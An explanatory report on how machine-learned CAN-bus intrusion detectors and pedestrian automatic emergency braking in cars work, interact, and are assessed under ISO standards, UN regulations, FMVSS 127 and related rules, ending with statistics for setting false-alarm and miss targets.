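# Machine-learned intrusion detection and driver-assistance perception in cars: how they are tested and assured

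## The two functions and the network they share

Intrusion detection and driver-assistance perception in modern cars increasingly rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to recorded data instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule. An intrusion detector monitors the messages between a car's internal computers and raises an alarm when the traffic looks malicious. A perception function identifies objects, lanes or signs in camera and radar data, and other software uses the results to warn the driver, steer or brake. Driver assistance covers levels 0 to 2 on the automation scale of the engineering society SAE, and the human driver stays responsible throughout.

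Reviewers cannot check a learned function by reading its rules, because nobody wrote any. To approve it, they need test results and an argument for why the tests resemble conditions on the road. The two functions also affect each other because they share a network. Even if a camera detects a pedestrian in time, the car will hit her if the brake request never reaches the brakes.

### The CAN bus

Electronic control units (ECUs) are the small computers that run functions such as engine management, braking and airbags. A modern car can have up to 100 of them, according to *A survey of learning-based intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle networks* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2026). Bosch developed the Controller Area Network, or CAN, in 1985 to reduce the weight, cost and complexity of wiring ECUs together. The ECUs on a CAN bus share one pair of wires. Each ECU broadcasts short messages,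 called frames, to all the others, which use the ones they need.

A frame in classical CAN has seven fields. The identifier, near the front, is 11 bits long in the standard format and 29 in the extended one. A control field gives the length of the data, and the data field holds up to 8 bytes, or up to 64 in a newer variant, CAN FD. The remaining fields mark the start and end of the frame, carry a checksum and let receivers acknowledge the frame.

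The identifier indicates what content the frame carries and how urgent it is, as *Network intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle network* (2019) explains. Althunayyan and colleagues write that it specifies the target ECU, which is misleading because the identifier is not an address and any unit on the bus may use any frame.

A 0 on the wire overrides a 1, and this determines which frame has priority. When two ECUs begin to transmit at the same moment, each sends its identifier bit by bit and reads back the wire. Suppose one identifier begins 001 and the other 010. Both ECUs send a 0 first. Then the second ECU sends a 1, reads a 0, and stays silent until the other frame is over. The frame with the lower identifier always goes first, and the conflict does not delay it.

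Traffic on the bus is very regular. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026), a paper on detecting forged traffic, notes that frames with the same identifier carry the same signals in the same layout, typically at a fixed rate. A signal is a single quantity, such as a wheel speed, a pedal position or a request to brake, and one frame often holds several. The manufacturer records which bits hold each signal, and on what scale, in a database (DBC) file that it keeps secret. Encodings differ even between models of the same make.

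Outside researchers therefore either work on the raw bytes or reconstruct the layout from recorded traffic. Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *CANShield*, warn that detectors built on raw bytes tend to raise many false alarms and give little explanation for them. A manufacturer's own engineers have the file that describes the layout, but an independent assessor faces the same limits as outside researchers unless the manufacturer shares it.

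None of the seven fields identifies the sender. An ECU can put any identifier on a frame, and receivers cannot tell which ECU sent it. The checksum does not prevent forgery. *Detecting Masquerade Attacks in Controller Area Networks Using Graph Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the checksum was designed to catch accidental corruption, and a forger can compute a valid one as easily as the genuine sender can.

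### Forged frames and silenced senders

Researchers usually sort attacks on the bus into fabrication, suspension and masquerade. In a fabrication attack, a rogue device or a compromised ECU adds forged frames while the genuine sender keeps transmitting. According to *ATHENA* (2025), which proposes a detector based on the vehicle's physics, this can work because ECUs act on the last frame they received for a given identifier. Fabrication includes flooding the bus with high-priority frames so that little else gets through, sending frames with random content, and sending chosen values to target one function.

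A suspension attack stops an ECU from transmitting, so its frames disappear. It demands less of the attacker, who does not need to control what the ECU sends. In a masquerade attack, the attacker stops the genuine sender from transmitting and sends forged frames in its place, using the same identifier and at the normal intervals.

Published test results sometimes fail to distinguish fabrication from masquerade. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) criticises two public collections of attack recordings because their "masquerade" attacks leave the genuine frames on the bus. The identifier then appears more often than it should, so a detector can catch the attack simply by counting frames. A high score on such recordings is weak evidence that a detector can handle an attacker who has silenced the genuine sender.

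For some years carmakers could reply that such attacks required physical access to the car. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that injected frames could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes, but critics answered that anyone who could reach the wiring could also cut a cable. The same groups achieved remote access a year later, without naming the car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) changed the argument by showing that a 2014 Jeep Cherokee could be reached over the mobile phone network. The Jeep's radio was connected to both of its CAN buses, one of which also linked the brakes, the power steering and the forward-facing camera. After compromising the radio in several stages, the two researchers could send frames to all of these units. Chrysler released a patch on 16 July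 2015 and recalled 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July, the day the mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked this route into the cars.

The brake and steering attacks that Valasek and Miller documented worked only at low speed, because they relied on diagnostic commands that most ECUs ignore above roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour. Short summaries of the case, including the one by Althunayyan and colleagues, tend to leave this out.

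Thieves can now buy devices that carry out bus attacks. *The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) reconstructs the theft of a Toyota RAV4 that belonged to the security researcher Ian Tabor. The thieves reached the CAN wiring from outside the car and attached a ready-made device, which sent forged frames that appeared to come from the smart key ECU. Sophisticated cryptography protected the radio link between key and car, but the frames that signalled a valid key to the engine were unprotected. The device could also stop other ECUs from transmitting, which is the capability that separates a masquerade from a fabrication. This left it as the only sender and neutralised hardware designed to destroy forged frames.

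The thefts continue. *3 Brazilians Arrested in Toyota Luxury Car Theft Case* (Jiji Press, February 2026) reports that Tokyo police seized a "CAN Invader" from suspects they link to about 50 stolen vehicles. The suspects deny the allegations. Toyota had better protected its latest models against the device, apparently without success. In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans electronic devices used in vehicle theft, and *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* (Auto Express) lists CAN injection devices among the law's targets.

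Tindell concludes that only cryptographic protection of the frames themselves defeats such a device once it is on the wiring. A message authentication code, a short number that only a holder of a secret key can compute, would let receivers reject frames from a device without the key. But authentication takes up bandwidth. The scheme in Autosar, an industry framework, uses four of a frame's eight data bytes for the code, and a rival scheme sends two frames for every original one. Somebody also has to create the keys, install them in the ECUs and keep them safe.

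Shahriar and colleagues consider such codes costly and cryptographically weak when they are short enough to fit, and call intrusion detection the most practical defence once an attacker is inside. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because authentication keeps out devices without a key but doesn't stop a compromised ECU that has one from sending false values under its own identifier. A detector that examines content is still useful against that attack.

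### How intrusion detectors work

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules, such as a list of permitted identifiers, a range for each value, or a minimum gap between frames. They are fast, and an engineer can explain every alarm, but they miss anything the rules don't cover. Anomaly detectors instead model normal traffic and flag departures from it, so in principle they can catch an attack that nobody has seen before.

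A model's input determines which attacks it can detect. Timing methods measure the interval between frames. If a frame is due every 20 milliseconds and three arrive in that time, something is adding frames. Methods based on message order learn which sequences of identifiers normally occur. Both need little enough computation to run on the modest processors in cars, and they work well against fabrication attacks. They miss a well-executed masquerade because it changes neither the timing nor the order of frames.

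That leaves the content of the frames or the electrical characteristics of the ECU that sent them. Shahriar and colleagues discount the electrical characteristics, citing a study that refuted the assumption that every ECU has a unique signature. Research was slow to take up masquerade attacks, which are harder to detect. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, cite an earlier review of 42 detectors in which 86% of the work addressed fabrication and 7% addressed masquerade, but they add that many newer studies target masquerade attacks.

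Content-based detectors exploit the fact that a car's signals move together. Some learn explicit associations, for instance that certain ranges of speed, engine revolutions and throttle position tend to occur within the same stretch of time. Others use a neural network to reconstruct or predict the signals. CANShield takes the reconstruction approach with autoencoders, networks in two parts. An encoder φ compresses a window of recent signal values x into a much shorter code, and a decoder ψ tries to rebuild the original from that code. Training uses normal traffic only and adjusts both parts to make the squared error

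‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖²

as small as possible. The short code leaves no room to memorise every value, so the network has to pick up the regularities. If an attacker then forges one wheel speed, at the right rhythm, the network tends to rebuild a speed that fits the other signals, and the gap between the rebuilt and the received value is large.

The size of that gap is the anomaly score, which measures how badly a piece of traffic fits the model of normal. The detector raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold τ. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Suppose an engineer sets τ so that only one harmless window in 1,000 scores above it. A detector that scores ten windows a second will then produce about 36 false alarms per hour of driving, if harmless windows on the road resemble those used to set the threshold.

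Designs differ in how they arrange the signals. CANShield lays them out in a grid of signals against time and runs several autoencoders over different time scales before combining their errors. CANet, another design that Koltai and colleagues tested, gives every identifier its own recurrent network, which retains a memory of earlier values, and merges these into one estimate of the state of the traffic. Because CANShield evaluates a stretch of traffic rather than single frames, its alarm does not identify the forged frame, which matters a good deal if the car is meant to respond to the attack.

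All of these methods assume that attacks look less like the training data than harmless driving does. This assumption is less reliable for rare but harmless events, such as emergency stops.

### From camera image to brake request

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. SMIRK is a research prototype for pedestrian AEB that exists only in simulation and has unusually open documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how it processes data. Radar detects and tracks objects ahead of the car. For each object on a collision course, the software calculates the time to collision, which in its simplest form is the distance divided by the closing speed. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car would reach a person standing 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds.

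When the time to collision drops below four seconds, SMIRK passes the camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. A runtime monitor rejects the input if it does not resemble the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the input, SMIRK brakes with full force.

Cars on sale intervene more gradually. Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* describes systems that merge camera and radar data, warn the driver, prepare the brakes and then apply them. Many let the driver override the intervention by steering or accelerating. Camera-based systems also need a tracking step, which links detections in successive images, estimates where the person is heading and keeps one stray detection from triggering the brakes. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres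 between images, so it travels another 1.4 metres before braking for each extra image the tracker waits for.

The chain can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking when none is there, and SMIRK's developers rated both failures. They gave a missed pedestrian very high severity but considered it highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. That controllability rating looks generous, because AEB matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian and so is not about to brake. They judged that ghost braking, an emergency stop with no pedestrian there, can also be fatal and that the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which uses SMIRK as its case, identifies the danger of ghost braking as a rear-end collision.

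### A brake request on a watched bus

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a car with a forward camera and pedestrian AEB. The camera's ECU sends the brake ECU a frame at a fixed rate, and the frame nearly always contains "no braking". When the AEB function triggers, the same frame contains a brake request instead. A learned intrusion detector monitors the bus from the gateway that connects the car's networks.

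This car is hypothetical, but it is similar to real ones. On the 2014 Jeep, the forward camera and the brakes shared a bus, and the collision-prevention system requested braking with an ordinary CAN frame. Valasek and Miller forged such requests on the Jeep and on a Toyota Prius. The Prius's brake ECU received forged requests to brake alongside genuine requests not to, acted on whichever came more often, and braked. The Jeep's brake ECU was designed to detect such contradictions and switched collision prevention off.

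The Jeep's behaviour is the safer of the two, but an attacker who cannot make the car brake can still disable its AEB, and the driver may not notice. In SMIRK's terms, the design avoids ghost braking but risks missing a pedestrian.

| Event | Traffic on the bus | Effect on the car | Clues for the intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of brake requests | Forged and genuine frames contradict each other | Brakes for nobody, or loses AEB | Extra frames, conflicting content |
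| Suspension of the camera's ECU | The frames stop | Loses AEB | Missing frames |
| Masquerade with "no braking" | Normal rhythm and normal content | Does not brake for a pedestrian | None, unless other signals reveal the pedestrian |
| Perception error: a shadow taken for a pedestrian | A genuine brake request | Ghost braking | None of forgery |
| Correct emergency stop | A genuine brake request | Stops in time | A rare pattern that resembles an attack |

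The masquerade is the hardest of the attacks to detect because the forged frame carries the most ordinary value, "no braking". A detector that compares signals can catch it only if the bus also carries evidence of the pedestrian, such as a list of the objects that the camera has found. If an independent ECU broadcasts such a list, a "no braking" frame becomes suspicious when the list shows a person 15 metres ahead, as does a brake request when the list is empty. The perception function can therefore improve the intrusion detector, provided the attacker does not control the list too.

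The detector can do harm by raising a false alarm during a correct emergency stop. Emergency stops are so rare that a few weeks of recorded normal driving may contain none. A model trained on those recordings may therefore assign a high anomaly score to a sudden brake request followed by a steep fall in all four wheel speeds, just when the frame carrying the request has to get through. A logged alarm would not affect braking, but if the car responds by blocking the frame or disabling AEB, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian that the camera and its neural network detected correctly. Tests of the perception function alone would not reveal this failure.

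The intrusion detector offers no protection when the perception system is wrong. If the camera mistakes a shadow for a person, or someone has altered the scene to deceive it, the right ECU still sends the brake request at the right time, so the bus carries no forged message for the detector to find. A low rate of missed network attacks is therefore no evidence about perception errors.

Development practice makes such interactions easy to overlook. SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority because the safety standard they followed does not cover it. That is reasonable for a simulated prototype, but in the example car it would leave nobody responsible for checking whether the intrusion detector raises a false alarm during a genuine emergency stop. This check needs recordings of bus traffic from real or staged AEB interventions.

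## Working out which rules apply and what evidence they ask for

The evidence developers have to produce for a function depends mostly on what the function can do to the car. An intrusion detector that can block frames could stop a genuine brake request, so it needs more evidence than one that only records its alarms. Similarly, a perception function that can brake the car needs more evidence than one that only warns the driver, because a driver can ignore a mistaken collision warning but not a mistaken emergency stop on a motorway.

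Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic and software faults, engineers list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause and grade each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction matters. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 (people can hardly avert the harm). Together, the grades determine the event's risk class, which is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or QM (quality management), which means that the standard adds no safety requirements of its own.

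Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the full table of combinations. When every grade is at least 1, the table reduces to a sum:

S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM.

Suppose the developers of the example car grade ghost braking S3, E3 and C3. These grades sum to 9, which gives ASIL C, the level Abbaspour and colleagues assign to some types of unintended braking. A mistaken warning might get S1, E3 and C1, which is QM. If a detector can block frames, the developers would also grade the loss of a brake request with a pedestrian ahead. Grades of S3, E2 and C2 give ASIL A, but if the developers accept that a driver who needs AEB is probably not looking at the road, C2 becomes C3 and the result is ASIL B. These grades are only illustrative,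 but a dispute over one grade can change the result by a whole level.

A detector that only logs has no such event to grade. Because it runs on the gateway that forwards the brake requests, its one safety requirement is that it must not use so much processor time that the requests arrive late. ISO 26262 calls this freedom from interference. A manufacturer that starts with logging and later switches on blocking through a software update therefore needs a new safety analysis, even if the model stays the same.

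### Faults, and failures without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor, corrupted memory or a programming error. It requires a hazard analysis, safety requirements that carry an ASIL, measures against faults, and tests of those measures. It takes the specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first level 3 system, uses potholes as an example. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for bad road surfaces, its failure to do so is not a malfunction, and no safety requirement follows.

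Their more serious objection is that ISO 26262 expects engineers to fix every error they find, which isn't possible for perception. If a system is required to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, enough testing will always turn up violations. Engineers can make these rarer but can't eliminate them.

ISO 21448 covers this remainder, which it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise when every part works as built but the function is not good enough, or when drivers misuse it in foreseeable ways. A typical case is a camera that misses a pedestrian against a low sun.

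The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe the work this requires in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Developers look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness, and reduce the risk from them. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones, for example in simulation. Finally, they must show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as being no greater than with a competent human driver. The manufacturer must choose and justify that criterion. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard is also vague about how to derive a performance figure for one component from a criterion for the whole vehicle.

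They make this complaint about level 3 and above. They consider the problem largely solved for levels 0 to 2, because the driver is there as a fallback. Their example is lane keeping. No driver can counter an extreme steering movement, so preventing one requires an ASIL D mechanism. A simple limit on steering force is enough, and it needs no perception. The driver can correct milder errors, so for those the team can set a target for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and demonstrate it by driving.

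This argument applies less well to AEB because AEB needs the full force of the brakes, whereas lane keeping is still useful with limited steering force. Developers can restrict the speeds at which AEB intervenes and how long it brakes, but a false intervention within those limits may still cause a rear-end collision. The argument for AEB therefore has to rely more on evidence about false interventions than the argument for lane keeping does.

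Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, warn against relying on the driver too readily. In their example, a level 2 function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software misidentifies a road beside the motorway as the motorway and offers the function on a road it can't handle. Under ISO 26262 they grade this as severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives a rating of QM, reasoning that the driver is responsible for activating the function in the right place. Under ISO 21448 the same severity and controllability are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. They then assume, without measuring it, that this risk is too high. The example does show that a QM rating is no reason to skip ISO 21448, although some development teams treat it as one.

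### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends both standards to components that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before, or instead of, a full standard. Abbaspour and colleagues read it as applying whenever an AI model contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. The pedestrian network in the example car meets that description, and so does a learned intrusion detector that can block a brake request, although its developers may think of it only as a security product.

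Much of the document concerns data. Each safety requirement for the AI system must link to dataset requirements, and the links must work in both directions. If the network must detect pedestrians at night, somebody has to specify the number and kind of night images the dataset needs. Anyone who later finds a gap in those images must be able to trace it to the safety requirement it weakens. The document also calls for a safety analysis of the model and its data, tests of the AI system alone and then inside the larger system, and monitoring in use. A modified AI system needs new approval before release.

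Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It gives neither a limit on how many pedestrians a network may miss nor a way to calculate one. Hodge and colleagues add that the document defines what a developer must achieve but prescribes no methods for verifying or quantifying it.

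Abbaspour and colleagues' motorway example shows how much this leaves open. They derive a requirement that allows the detector one false classification in ten hours of driving, and they mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible target for the vehicle. At 100 km/h, the detector's limit is one false classification per 1,000 kilometres, which is a thousand times the vehicle's target rate. The two figures are compatible only if no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event. A developer would need separate evidence for that, about drivers as well as software.

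ISO/PAS 8800 leaves methods open, so two assessors can apply it conscientiously and accept quite different evidence. One argument for leaving them open is that prescribed tests would soon be out of date. The lack of targets is a smaller problem for driver assistance than at level 3, because a team can test the finished function on the vehicle, although it still has to decide when the network is good enough to put in the car.

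### Cybersecurity engineering and UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is the equivalent standard for attacks. Its central method is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers work out what an attacker might do, how feasible it is and how much harm would follow. The results lead to cybersecurity goals, a concept for meeting them, reports on verification and validation, and monitoring after the sale. The standard does not prescribe technologies or set a minimum detection rate. If engineers choose an intrusion detector to reduce a particular risk, the evidence has to show that it does.

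The ISO standards are voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in the EU, the UK, Japan and other places that apply it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and then a separate approval for each vehicle type. For each type, the manufacturer must implement measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks", support its own monitoring and supply data for investigating attacks.

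This does not require a learned detector. The regulation names no detection technique, and its annex of threats and countermeasures is milder than its main text. Under the annex, measures to detect malicious messages on the CAN bus "should be considered", while measures to detect and recover from flooding of the bus "shall be employed". A fixed rule that counts frames can detect flooding. A masqueraded "no braking" frame is harder to detect and comes under the milder wording. A manufacturer still can't ignore it, because the main text also requires protection against every risk that the manufacturer's own assessment identifies. Message authentication could provide that protection instead of a detector, or alongside one.

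Detection does not have to take place in the car. Guidelines from the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022), which relay the UN's interpretation of that year, allow the measures to be located in the manufacturer's servers or the mobile network. They also allow measures that prevent further attacks after a first one has been analysed. Under this interpretation, cars that upload their logs to a competent team of analysts could satisfy the detection requirement.

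The Italian guidelines are more specific about test evidence. The manufacturer can submit the verification and validation reports from ISO/SAE 21434. It should explain what it tested and why, which method it used, who did the work, and what counted as a pass. Under the guidelines, a manufacturer does not meet the requirement for a testing process if it takes vendors' claims at face value or infers security from the absence of known problems. A supplier's accuracy figure for its detector is therefore not enough without some account of the traffic and attacks used to test it. Suppliers cannot obtain approval under Regulation 155 themselves; only vehicle manufacturers can, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority.

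The regulation sets no pass mark. Each approval authority adopts its own minimum performance levels and uploads them to a database that the other authorities can read and comment on. Italy's assessors score each requirement 0, 1 or 2. China's expert told a UN working party in May 2022 that the lack of pass/fail criteria was making it difficult to draft a national standard from the regulation, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. It helps a manufacturer to ask its authority for the criteria before designing the tests.

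The authority, or a technical service acting for it, also tests a sample of the vehicle's security measures, focusing on the high risks. After approval, the manufacturer has to report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its measures still work. For a learned detector, that confirmation needs data from cars in use, because a good score from the year of approval can't show how well the detector catches attacks that appeared later.

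### Software updates and continuous assistance

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates. Before releasing one, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects a type-approved system. The manufacturer must also keep records of which software each vehicle type should have, protect updates against tampering, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. Retraining a network changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a retrained network goes through this process even if no ordinary code has changed. The regulation gives no method for deciding whether the new network is as good as the old one. If the update affects cybersecurity performance, Regulation 155 separately requires the manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the vehicle.

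UN Regulation 171 applies to driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises. AEB intervenes only in an emergency, and in passenger cars it falls under UN Regulation 152. If the example car also used its camera for motorway assistance, Regulation 171 would apply to that function. It requires the system to check that the driver stays engaged. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must also demonstrate a safety management system every three years and report annually on how the systems perform in operation. A fault in the shared perception software could therefore lead to reports under Regulation 171 even if AEB had passed every test in Regulation 152.

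### The American AEB standard and its disputed deadline

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and need no approval before sale. Congress ordered a standard for AEB in 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 as FMVSS 127 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Its requirements cover the finished car's behaviour and apply whether or not the perception is learned.

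*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires AEB to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. The car must avoid contact in the tests, which cover a narrower speed range for vehicles ahead. To limit false braking, the standard also includes false-activation tests, in which the system must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

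One clause requires the AEB system to notify the driver with a warning light if it detects a malfunction or adjusts its performance so that it no longer meets the standard. A new car that switched off collision prevention in response to contradictory brake requests, as the 2014 Jeep did, would probably break this rule unless it also turned on the warning light. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a separate intrusion detector orders the shutdown, because the clause refers to malfunctions and to adjustments by the AEB system itself. The cautious design is to show the warning light in either case.

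These requirements are due to apply to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, and manufacturers have opposed them from the start. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued in January 2025 and called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). It objected in particular to the requirement to avoid hitting vehicles ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in April, in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, that the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers uncertain about the rule.

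On 24 November 2026, NHTSA issued a notice of proposed rulemaking that would delay the automatic emergency braking deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, although NHTSA's press release is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) correctly says the agency is "seeking to extend" the deadline. Until a final rule is issued, 2029 remains the legal date and the one to plan for.

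The agency's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, so the rule's requirements may change along with its date.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group says that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also says the delay is hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy autonomous vehicles faster, since those vehicles also rely on automatic braking.

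The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks. IIHS explains that a car meets the industry's 2016 voluntary commitment if AEB cuts its speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car can do that and still hit the obstacle. Many current models do much better, but having AEB is not evidence that a car meets FMVSS 127. NHTSA's results from model year 2025 cars are also weak evidence of what manufacturers could build by 2029, because those cars were largely designed before the rule existed. Results from prototypes designed to meet the standard would make the agency's case stronger.

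### The EU AI Act and China

The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars to the type-approval system. A learned AEB function can count as high-risk under the Act, but most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly to systems covered by the vehicle-approval laws, which are listed in a separate part of its annex. The requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, reach carmakers only through future vehicle rules, and the European Commission must take them into account when it writes those rules.

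The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters little for the example car because those duties do not bind it directly. Its developers should watch for changes to the type-approval rules instead.

China has a mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for the vehicle, which addresses part of the difficulty the Chinese expert raised. In September 2025, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard, planned to apply from 2027, for combined driver assistance, China's term for level 2 functions that control steering and speed together. As with Regulation 171, a car with only AEB falls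 outside that category.

### The rules applied to the example car

| Rule | Pedestrian AEB | Learned intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Risk classes for ghost braking and lost braking due to faults | Freedom from interference; a risk class if it can block frames |
| ISO 21448 | Pedestrians missed or imagined without any fault | False alarms that block a genuine brake request |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data and tests for the network | The same, if it can block frames |
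| ISO/SAE 21434 | Forged or missing brake requests as threats | Reports showing that it reduces those threats |
| UN Regulation 155 | Part of the vehicle's risk assessment | One possible detection measure; test results and yearly confirmation |
| UN Regulation 156 | Assessment of each retrained network | The same |
| UN Regulation 171 | Not applicable to AEB alone | Not applicable |
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Whole-car performance from September 2029, unless NHTSA finalises the delay | Warning light if its response disables AEB |
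| EU AI Act | Indirect, through type approval | Indirect at most |
| China | GB 44495 for the vehicle's cybersecurity | GB 44495 |

None of these rules explicitly requires evidence that a blocking detector lets a genuine emergency brake request through. Regulation 155 requires the risk assessment to consider interactions between a vehicle's elements, but it is about attacks, and this case doesn't involve one. ISO 21448 fits better, provided the safety team treats the detector as part of the AEB function, since the brake request has to pass through it.

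## Setting target rates for misses and false alarms

The rules let developers choose most of their own pass marks. To set one, developers have to convert the harm they will tolerate into an error rate, then work out how much testing that rate requires. Figures below without a named source are illustrations, not recommended limits.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) uses 1,551,508 frames, of which 49,663 are malicious. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 96.8% of these frames correctly while missing every attack. On the road, where attacks are much rarer, its accuracy would be almost 100%.

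Developers need separate targets for misses and false alarms. They also need to state the false alarm target as a number per hour, year or kilometre, because a small percentage can still mean many alarms. An intrusion detector that makes one decision a second, or 3,600 an hour, raises 3.6 false alarms an hour at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

A detector that makes one decision per second makes 1.08 million decisions a year in a car driven for 300 hours. If the manufacturer will tolerate one false alarm per car per year, the false alarm rate can be at most about 1 in 1.08 million decisions. Even at that rate, a fleet of a million cars produces about 2,700 false alarms a day. That may be acceptable if the cars only log them, but probably not if each one disables AEB.

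### How much testing a target needs

A test without false alarms does not show that the rate is zero. If each decision has a probability p of being a false alarm, and decisions are independent, the chance of getting through n decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If no event occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound p on the event rate is about 3/n when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p. This is called the rule of three.

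To show that it meets a target of 1 false alarm in 1.08 million decisions, the detector has to make 3.24 million decisions without a false alarm, which takes 900 hours of driving. A test on 2.5 hours of clean traffic contains only 9,000 decisions. Even if the test produces no false alarms, the upper bound on the rate is 3/9,000, which is 1.2 false alarms an hour, or 360 a year against a target of one. The public recordings that Hossain and Moriano used last little more than 3.5 hours, including the attacks.

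The same reasoning applies to AEB on a test track, although the approximation is poor for a handful of trials. After five runs without contact, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, so the result is compatible with a car that hits the dummy in almost half of its runs. Reducing the bound to 10% takes 29 runs without contact, and reducing it to 1% takes 299.

Engineers can learn more from a few runs by measuring how far from the dummy the car stops, since five stops two metres away are better evidence than five stops two centimetres away. Werling and colleagues likewise model the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle instead of counting passes and fails, because a late detection can still reduce the collision speed.

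### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one window of traffic in 10 million contains an attack. The detector catches 99% of attack windows and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. In 10 million windows it will raise, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. If b is the share of windows that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

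share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Raising d to 100% hardly changes the result. Reducing f to 1 in 10 million would make about half of the alarms real. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there is still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate means.

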